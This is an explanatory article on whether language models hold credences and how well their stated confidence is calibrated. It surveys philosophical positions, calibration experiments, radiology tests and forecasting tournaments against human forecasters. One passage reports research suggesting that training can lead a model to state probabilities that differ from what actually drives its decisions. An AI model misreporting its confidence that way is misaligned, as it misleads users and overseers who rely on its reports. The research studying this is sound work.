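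The normalised principle corrects the total by dividing the affirmative share by the sum of the affirmative and negative shares, which gives 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. Leaving out "triangle" is reasonable, but the rule also leaves out "Probably" and "Perhaps", which express an attitude to the claim as much as "Yes" does. Including them would require deciding how much confidence each word expresses, which the token probabilities don't determine. If both count as 0.7, the credence is 0.90, and if both count as 0.5, it is about 0.87.

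Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can change all the probabilities again. Keeling and Street conclude that a successful principle would have to be very complex, and that it is unclear what that principle would be.

Someone who only wants a useful elicited probability can calculate all three figures for a thousand questions, compare them with the outcomes and keep the rule that works best. They don't have to claim that 0.60, 0.75 or 0.94 is what the model believes.

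### Reading credence off choices

Another tradition infers credences from people's choices. Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among gambles are consistent enough, exactly one set of credences represents that person as maximising expected utility. Suppose a film fan is offered a bet that pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If she prefers the bet to a 70% chance of a dollar, but prefers a 90% chance of a dollar to the bet, her credence that Fincher directed the film lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Strict behaviourists hold that a credence is only a summary of such choices.

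Keeling and Street doubt that researchers on language models mean this, because those researchers mostly cite reports and repeated answers as evidence rather than choices. Herrmann and Levinstein also see a practical obstacle, since a model can't collect money and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could. Two papers from 2026 get around this obstacle.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make no assumption about what a model values. They ask it for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, what to do about the same patient. Then they test whether a "near-rational" agent could hold the stated probability as its belief and make the same choices. Such an agent favours better options but may choose with some randomness. The test has two conditions:

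1. Once the stated probability is known, the choice must carry no further information about whether the patient is ill.
2. As the stated probability rises, choices must shift towards the actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill.

An invented example shows how a calibrated model could fail the first condition. A model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of being ill and recommends treatment for half of them. Of the 100 it would treat, 45 are ill, and of the other 100, 15 are. Since 60 of the 200 are ill, the 30% is perfectly calibrated. But an agent whose only belief about each patient was "30%" could not have picked out the patients more likely to be ill, so the model's choices depend on information missing from its stated probability. In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities omitted some of the information reflected in the models'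 choices, though not much for the strongest models.

The second condition is needed because a model that gave random numbers and made random choices would meet the first. Meeting both shows that something with beliefs could have produced the results, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number can account for many different outputs. They used three tasks: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they collected one stated probability, two ratings on a scale and thirteen decisions. Some of the decisions posed the same problem in different terms. In one prompt they told the model to act if the probability exceeded one third, in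 another they offered it a bet that would win two points or lose one, and in another they counted a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number between 0 and 1, and that every output depends on this number and on chance. They estimated the number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined.

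This method addresses Keeling and Street's objection about chance, because it treats every output as a noisy sign of the hidden number. It also provides good evidence that a strong model's stated probability is connected to what the model does elsewhere. However, the questions concerned events such as illness, and a model's confidence in its own answers may work differently. A hospital risk score linked to sixteen fixed rules would also get a perfect result on the test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

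They also looked at whether such a belief would belong to the trained model or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the question. Two users who asked the same model the same question could therefore be dealing with different hidden numbers.

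### Interpretivism and quasi-beliefs

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, so on their view results like Smolin and Wilder's are direct evidence of belief. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates the reasoning by comparing people with apples. On this view, people have beliefs and desires, and apples don't, because beliefs and desires explain what people do but not what apples do. If they also explain a model's outputs more easily than its implementation details do, the model has them too. Such results should therefore make even someone who only thinks interpretivism might be right somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

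DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. The hospital risk score may be an example, since one could predict its outputs perfectly by treating it as a believer. An interpretivist can answer that the score's formula predicts them just as well, so talk of belief adds nothing. Nobody has a comparably simple formula for a large language model. But this answer makes belief depend partly on how well people understand a system, and it would be odd if a model lost its beliefs because researchers had worked out how it functions.

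In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers sets this dispute aside by describing models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. One could similarly speak of a quasi-credence of 0.8. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to a thread of conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware, which fits the finding that earlier reasoning affects later probabilities. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he has also argued that AI systems have probabilities that can be called credences.

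Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the weaker notion too permissive, because even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about them. The difference between ELIZA and a modern model seems to him to be more than one of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more open to differences of degree. He thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which only maps text to probabilities, but that the word becomes more appropriate as people build the model into systems that do more.

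More experiments may not lead these writers to agree. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

### Whether the numbers only repeat how people talk

On a more deflationary view, a stated percentage reflects only habits of speech. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, write that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. If writers online put "I'm 90% sure" beside careful and careless claims alike, a model trained to continue their text will tend to do the same. All three work with a company developing a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is still a good reason to test a model's percentages before trusting them.

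This doesn't show that the percentages can't be more than a habit of phrasing. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to a similar argument, that models only predict text and so can't track truth. They point out that what training rewards does not determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Likewise, a system that represents how well established a claim is might be better at predicting what well-informed writers say about it. Smolin and Wilder's results also count against the deflationary view, at least for the strongest models, because a habit of phrasing would not predict which bets a model accepts about the same patient in reply to a different prompt.

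A defender of the imitation view can say that the model imitates a consistent person, giving the number and making the choices that person would. A functionalist will answer that doing this for new patients requires an internal state that tracks the risk and drives both the number and the choices. That state is a credence by the functionalist's definition, whatever the model is imitating. Someone who thinks a credence must be the model's own may attribute it to the imitated character instead. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so no test of outputs can decide between them.

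Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that outputs "80%" has not stated anything, honestly or dishonestly. Calibration would still be possible, because a reader can supply the meaning of "80%", as a driver does with a fuel gauge. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also links the study of chatbots to the way people learn from scientific instruments.

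### Which kind of honesty calibration can support

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some models have credences. Four models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Credence in each answer | Stated confidence | Share right | Stated confidence matches the frequency | Stated confidence matches the credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
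| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | Nothing to match |

The first model is subjectively honest but badly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. They also suggest that later training may lead a model to give distorted probabilities that don't reflect what governs its decisions. In the second model, such a distortion happens to improve calibration.

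The last three models get the same result on a calibration test, so calibration alone can support objective honesty but not subjective honesty. It supports objective honesty only about how often answers with a given percentage are right. All three calibrated models still gave 30 wrong answers.

Testing subjective honesty needs a second source of evidence about the model, such as its choices or an internal representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Developers have practical reasons to want such a test. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may have put too high a probability on its first diagnosis or given too much weight to the burden of answering more questions. These faults need different fixes, and a calibrated percentage that plays no part in the system's decisions won't help a developer tell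 them apart, although it may still be useful to the patient.

If a model has no credences, it can't report them honestly or dishonestly, but the wording of its replies still matters. Saying "I am 70% sure" would suggest an inner state the model doesn't have. It could instead say "About 70% of answers like this one are right," which a calibration test can check.

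## Experiments with questions whose answers are known

Most tests of stated confidence use questions that already have an answer key. They follow the same steps:

1. Researchers choose a set of questions with known answers.
2. They prompt a model for an answer and for the probability that the answer is right.
3. A program, a person or another model grades the answer.
4. The researchers compare the probabilities with the grades, usually by expected calibration error or the Brier score.

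These steps use only the model's output, even when the prompt contains words about mental states. Michael and colleagues asked the model for a probability that was "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is" that the answer was right. Their design does not show whether the model had a belief to report.

The design also does not show whether a model worked out an answer or had seen the question and its answer during training. Either could justify high confidence on that question, but a model that had memorised the test might do worse on new questions.

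Researchers were applying this design to language models by 2022. ffrench-Constant and colleagues credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Tian and colleagues (2023) studied chat models trained on human feedback and found that asking for a probability could produce useful figures. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. Since then, many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, so researchers who compare commercial models rely more on stated confidence. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have become common. Newer results show that a more recent model is not always better calibrated.

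### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their planned analyses in advance. They tested eleven models released between early 2024 and mid-2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 are at least a year newer. Companies marketed five as reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The other six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

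Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, but the results differed greatly between question sets. The table shows simple averages over the eleven models for five of the six sets.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | 10 |
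| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84% | 59% | 25 |

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions. With only science and reading questions, the same models would have looked underconfident. The overall confidence and accuracy figures are less certain than the gap between them. If every question counts equally, the published results for each model average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which suggests that Michael and colleagues combined or scored some answers differently to reach their overall figures of 88% and 79%.

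Results on the 86 logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model. Four models solved more than 95% of the puzzles, with an average stated confidence of 94%. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, with an average stated confidence of 78%, and accounted for nearly all the overconfidence.

HaluEval fits the pattern less neatly than the table suggests. The prompt supplies an answer, describes it as the model's own and asks how likely it is to be right. The researchers made about half the answers false, so the 52% results from the test's design and doesn't measure how hard the models found it. Overconfidence here means endorsing supplied answers too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average probability of 96%, while o3 gave them 54%.

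The model o3 is also an exception to the general finding. Its stated confidence was below its accuracy on every set in the table except HaluEval, where it was less than two points above. On the reading questions, its stated confidence averaged 76% and its accuracy was 98%.

On hard questions, the stated confidence of smaller models can be much further from their accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that answered MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models were right between 16% and 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

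People can show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy on hard cases. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), a Hebrew news article, describes a study of professionals who read X-rays. On difficult cases they were right about 37% of the time, but their confidence stayed very high.

### Why noise is enough to produce the pattern

A program with no psychology can show the same effect, even if it is perfectly calibrated, so the effect does not prove that models share a psychological weakness with people.

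Suppose a program labels each of 400 answers with a percentage. Half the questions are hard, and 50% of the answers to them are right. The other half are easy, and 90% of those answers are right. The program isn't given the difficulty of each question, but it has a clue to the difficulty that is correct 75% of the time. It labels an answer 60% if the clue indicates a hard question and 80% if it indicates an easy one.

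| Questions | Labelled 60% | Labelled 80% | Average label | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hard | 150 (75 right) | 50 (25 right) | 65% | 50% |
| 200 easy | 50 (45 right) | 150 (135 right) | 75% | 90% |
| All 400 | 200 (120 right) | 200 (160 right) | 70% | 70% |

Exactly 60% of the answers labelled 60% are right, as are exactly 80% of those labelled 80%. Yet the program is 15 points overconfident on the hard questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. Accuracy is 40 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but the average label is only 10 points higher, because the clue is noisy. Sorting the questions by difficulty uses information that the program didn't have.

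Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the effect in people. They also present the effect in models as a parallel that helps explain where human and machine confidence come from. The parallel may explain very little, because any imperfect indicator of accuracy will tend to vary less with difficulty than accuracy does. A fuel gauge with a sticky needle, for example, would read too high on a nearly empty tank and too low on a full one.

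Noise alone doesn't explain why the models were overconfident on average, since the program's average label matches its overall accuracy. One reason might be that the test contained more hard questions than the models' confidence was suited to. If the program had labelled only the 200 hard questions, it would have been 15 points overconfident overall. Michael and colleagues add that a system can't allow for missing relevant facts if nothing indicates that they are missing. This needn't be a psychological weakness either, since a program that estimates the risk of a flight delay from a list of causes will underestimate it if the list is incomplete.

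The models' rounding is better evidence of human influence. On questions about life expectancy, the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of replies and the reasoning models in 61%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such values. People round in the same way, and noise wouldn't favour round numbers. But a model could learn this from text that people wrote, so the rounding is evidence of imitation, not of a shared way of judging.

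### Checking confidence against actuarial tables

Michael and colleagues could calculate the correct probability for each question in their sixth question set, LifeEval, so they didn't have to judge stated confidence by single right or wrong answers. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

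The correct probability comes from tables of death rates for 2022 published by the US Social Security Administration. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

P(death within r years of g) = sum of S(a) × q(a) for every age a from g − r to g + r.

S(a) is the probability that the person lives to age a, given their sex and present age, and q(a) is the probability that someone who reaches age a dies at that age. Suppose the product S(a)q(a) is 3.2% at each of ages 77, 78 and 79. A guess of 78 then has a 9.6% chance of being within one year of the truth.

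With a margin of one year, the hardest condition, the models' guesses had an average 9.6% chance of being close enough, but their stated confidence averaged 34.2%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 92.0% and 80.5%. Over all the questions, the models' guesses had about a 53% chance of success, close to the 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The overconfidence on narrow margins therefore came from the stated percentages, not from poor guesses about lifespan.

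The two groups of models differed greatly.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average correct probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with correct probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Points of overconfidence added per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

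In the last row, the difficulty of a question is 100% minus the chance that the best possible guess would succeed. A value of 0 would mean stated confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and a value of 1 would mean it didn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest model, had a value of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, although the prompt gave the margin in plain words.

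Some models may have done well because they had seen the death rates in training. To check, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the written reasoning in all the replies. It judged that there was strong evidence of access to actuarial tables in about 71% of the replies from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and one of the 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 was still well calibrated on the 692 questions where the check found no sign of the tables, with an expected calibration error of 0.037. The check can't detect a model that uses the tables without mentioning them, but good results apparently didn't depend on quoting actuarial figures.

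Recalling the tables would be a problem in a test of how well a model can estimate an unfamiliar probability. But a reader who wants a reliable percentage benefits from the recall, because a figure from a good table has stronger grounds than one worked out from general impressions.

LifeEval also avoids much of the reference-class problem because each question specifies a class, such as American men who have reached 25. The correct probability is objective for that class but could be wrong for a particular man whose health is known. The calculation also assumes that death rates at every age stay at 2022 levels, so the answer for young people is partly a convention. That is unlikely to matter much to the main result, since a different mortality table would not turn a chance of about 10% into one of about 34%.

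### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Public question sets may appear in training data, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. A quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for particular words in well-known books. The rest concern facts that nobody could establish without special access. The researchers tested fifteen models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, the newest from early 2026. A volunteer with internet access also answered all the questions and had one minute for each.

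The published ranking uses the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. One way to adjust for this is to compare each participant's score with the score from always stating that participant's overall accuracy as the confidence. If a participant answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, this baseline is a(1 − a).

| Participant | Share right | Brier score | Constant forecaster's score | Improvement |
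|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had almost the same Brier score. Gemini scored well largely because it got more questions right. The volunteer got fewer right but gave percentages that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The last two models' percentages were no better than giving the same percentage for every question. Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or at least 80%, and its accuracy was nearly the same in both cases.

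ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can match or exceed the human baseline. The evidence for this is thin, because the baseline is one person, and the lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

They also report that five models did worse than a random guesser's 0.1875, but this comparison puts models with high accuracy at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.191 with 67% of its answers right. Giving the same confidence for every one of those answers would have scored 0.220 at best, so the model's percentages were still informative.

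Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test and had the worst score, behind both Gemini models of the previous generation. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones. More reasoning effort may also help. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but did not improve further at the high setting. The best model, Opus 4.6, was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

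### How the procedure can create or hide miscalibration

Grading errors can be very large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the grading program read only the first character of each reply. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the program marked them wrong. The average measured accuracy of five models fell from 80% to 14%.

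The researchers then had the models add a final letter to the same reasoning, and average accuracy returned to 81%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy went from 90% to 10% and back to 90%. If that model had stated 90% confidence throughout, the faulty grading would have falsely shown 80 percentage points of overconfidence.

A model may also fail to give a readable confidence figure. In the same experiments, a follow-up message asked each model to state its confidence as a decimal. After one wording of the original question, Mistral-7B gave a readable figure for only 1 of 500 film-review snippets. With three other wordings, the share of readable figures ranged from 29% to 100% across the five question sets. An average over all the prompts would have hidden the failure.

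The researchers also asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, to see whether the overconfidence on MMLU-Pro depended on the format. All five models stayed overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than ten points for four of them.

Any way of handling unusable replies can skew the results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* leaves out any combination of model, question set and prompt for which fewer than 80% of the figures were readable. Michael and colleagues dropped individual replies, including 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the missing puzzles were harder than the others, the reported accuracy is too high, and the reported overconfidence could be too high or too low.

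The 25% confidence that ffrench-Constant and colleagues assign to unusable replies can mislead too. Most refusals in their test came from questions about words in books, which some models declined to answer for copyright reasons. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to almost 19% of all questions. A copyright refusal doesn't indicate how likely the model was to answer correctly, but the scoring treats it as an admission of guessing.

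Token probabilities have these problems too. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare them with stated confidence, but their prompts asked for reasoning first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. For multiple-choice questions, researchers must also decide whether to divide a letter's probability by the total for all the valid letters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, this choice alone changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average, which is larger than many of the differences between models.

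### Radiology cases and the option to decline

In medicine, a system may be more useful if it can pass difficult cases to a person. A laboratory at Ashoka University in India has built a test around this idea. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version, which compared general-purpose models with human experts on diagnosis. The best model was right about 30% of the time. Within months, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for a newer model, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

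The second version, RadLE 2.0, also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the laboratory gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model either gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

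Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, yet it scored at least 230 points below them. Because their accuracy was similar, most of that difference must come from the confidence attached to right and wrong diagnoses, and from how often each declined to answer. The laboratory says that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medical use attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

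The scoring gives a good reason to decline doubtful cases but may not reward accurate confidence beyond that. Suppose gains and losses match at every level of confidence. If a diagnosis has probability p of being right and g points are at stake, the expected score is

p × g − (1 − p) × g = g(2p − 1).

When p is above one half, the expected score is largest at the highest level of confidence, whether p is 0.55 or 0.95. When p is below one half, "I don't know" is best. A system that maximized only its expected score would never use the levels in between. The score therefore measures how well a system separates cases above even odds from cases below them, but not whether its intermediate confidence levels are accurate. A confidence of 3 out of 4, like the word "probably", needs an agreed frequency before anyone can check its calibration.

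Some models in the test gave high ratings to many wrong diagnoses. Others did better, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the laboratory's index of how well a system hands over uncertain cases. The Decoder concludes that the models "lack any sense of their own limits", but the test did not measure that. Radiologists deciding whether to use such a system need to know how often it gives high ratings to wrong diagnoses in their own kind of cases, and that rate is the same whatever the system can or can't sense. The laboratory has announced a full scientific paper with an analysis of the errors.

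### Changing the evidence in the prompt

All these experiments compare confidence with outcomes. In *From Evidence to Belief*, researchers instead changed the evidence in the prompt and checked whether confidence followed. They used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and took questions from three sets, including SciQ. Each question came either alone or with one of six kinds of passage:

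| Passage with the question (SciQ) | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: right | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Original supporting text | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| About half of that text | 93% | 77% | 95% | 82% |
| Original text plus false sentences | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| Right answer reached by luck | 84% | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| False version of the text | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
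| Text about another question | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. False evidence lowered accuracy more than it lowered confidence, and only one of the two models, GPT-4o, became less confident by a statistically significant amount. The worst result was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a false worked solution in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93% and lowered its accuracy from 8% to 2%.

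The researchers compared these results with three rules from Bayesian epistemology for how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. Supporting evidence should raise the probability of a hypothesis, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The researchers concluded that the models follow the first rule but don't reliably follow the other two.

The experiment is only a loose test of these rules, because they apply to one fixed hypothesis, while the models reported a confidence in whatever answer they produced. In one of the paper's examples, a false passage changes the answer from mitochondria to chloroplasts, with a reported confidence of 0.8. The probability of mitochondria may have fallen sharply, as the rule requires, but the experiment didn't measure it. A fairer test would ask for the probability of the same answer before and after the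 model is given the passage.

A passage about another question is no reason to doubt an answer about cells, so by the Bayesian rule irrelevant text should not have changed GPT-3.5's confidence. But the text also lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points. Average confidence fell by the same amount, which kept pace with the drop in accuracy and left the model about 18 points overconfident, as before. Its expected calibration error still rose from 0.18 to 0.26, so confidence matched accuracy less closely at particular levels of confidence.

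Passages that reach the right answer by luck show even more clearly the difference between how strong the evidence is and whether the answer is right. They describe someone who guessed or had a vague memory, which is weak evidence. Both models were right more often with these passages, because every guess in them was correct, but their stated confidence didn't rise. The researchers interpret this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence, but the stated confidence could equally show that the models gave a lucky guess about as much weight as it deserved. On TriviaQA, the third set of questions, GPT-3.5 stated 82% confidence with such passages and was right 97% of the time. It looks underconfident only because the researchers selected guesses that were right.

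In a second experiment, the researchers compared strong and weak evidence for the same answer: respected sources against anonymous posts, detailed passages against general ones, recent findings against older ones, and controlled experiments against casual observation. Stated confidence and sampling agreement were higher with the stronger evidence, but token probability was not. Accuracy didn't always improve. It was sometimes lower with respected sources and detailed passages than with the weaker alternatives, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

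This doesn't show that the models were wrong to give more weight to respected sources. Every passage contained the right answer, so anonymous posts were as reliable as respected sources in this experiment, but outside it readers have good reason to trust respected sources more. A test of both sensible weighting and calibration would need weak sources that are wrong more often than respected ones. If the anonymous posts were right 60% of the time and the respected sources 95%, stating more confidence with the respected sources could improve a model's calibration.

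## Forecasts of events that have not yet happened

When a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election that hasn't taken place, the figure is a claim about the evidence available on the day of the forecast. It can't be an answer remembered from training, as the name of the director of *Fight Club* may be, because the training data can't contain the result.

On questions with an answer key, a well-informed respondent could state 100% every time and be right, which would earn a perfect Brier score of zero. But evidence about the future usually leaves the outcome open, so even the best possible forecasts score above zero, and nobody knows how far above. Live tests therefore compare models with crowds and expert forecasters.

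### How live tests work

The organisers fix the questions and the rules for settling them in advance. They record each forecast before anyone knows the outcome and score it afterwards.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated test of how well language models forecast events that have not yet happened. Half the questions in each round come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. A program generates the other half from data series, such as share prices. The test compares the models' forecasts with those of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

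Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for bots, which typically combine language models with a news search. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

### Results up to September 2026

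For its main comparison, Metaculus chose the best bots by their results on the other questions and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combined the Pros' forecasts the same way. A negative score means the bots were less accurate than the Pros.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
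| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring result is compatible with a small lead for either team. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot.

In July 2026, the organisers of ForecastBench reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from Cassi AI in first place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest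 because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness and plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the market half of the test as of 11 August. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day forecasts were due. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on other questions. The two leads differ by about 0.005, much less than the uncertainty in either.

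In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. Winning against so many entrants depends partly on luck, so the Cup is weaker evidence of typical accuracy than the team comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results.

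### Where the gains come from

All these rankings use a single score that combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to assign higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A system whose forecasts are all somewhat too extreme could still rank highly if it discriminates well. Unlike a leaderboard rank, a calibration curve would show this error, because it plots the share of events that happened against the stated probability.

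Recalibration gives indirect evidence about calibration. Developers often use Platt scaling, which converts a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result back to a probability. They fit a and b to past forecasts and their outcomes. If a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, as they do with temperature scaling, so any improvement comes from better calibration.

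*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two earlier tournaments. The bots' probabilities were therefore noticeably miscalibrated. A correction of this size can change whether a model beats human forecasters. In a test on 177 past questions, a model beat the human crowd only after scaling, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The model scored 0.0999 before scaling and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952.

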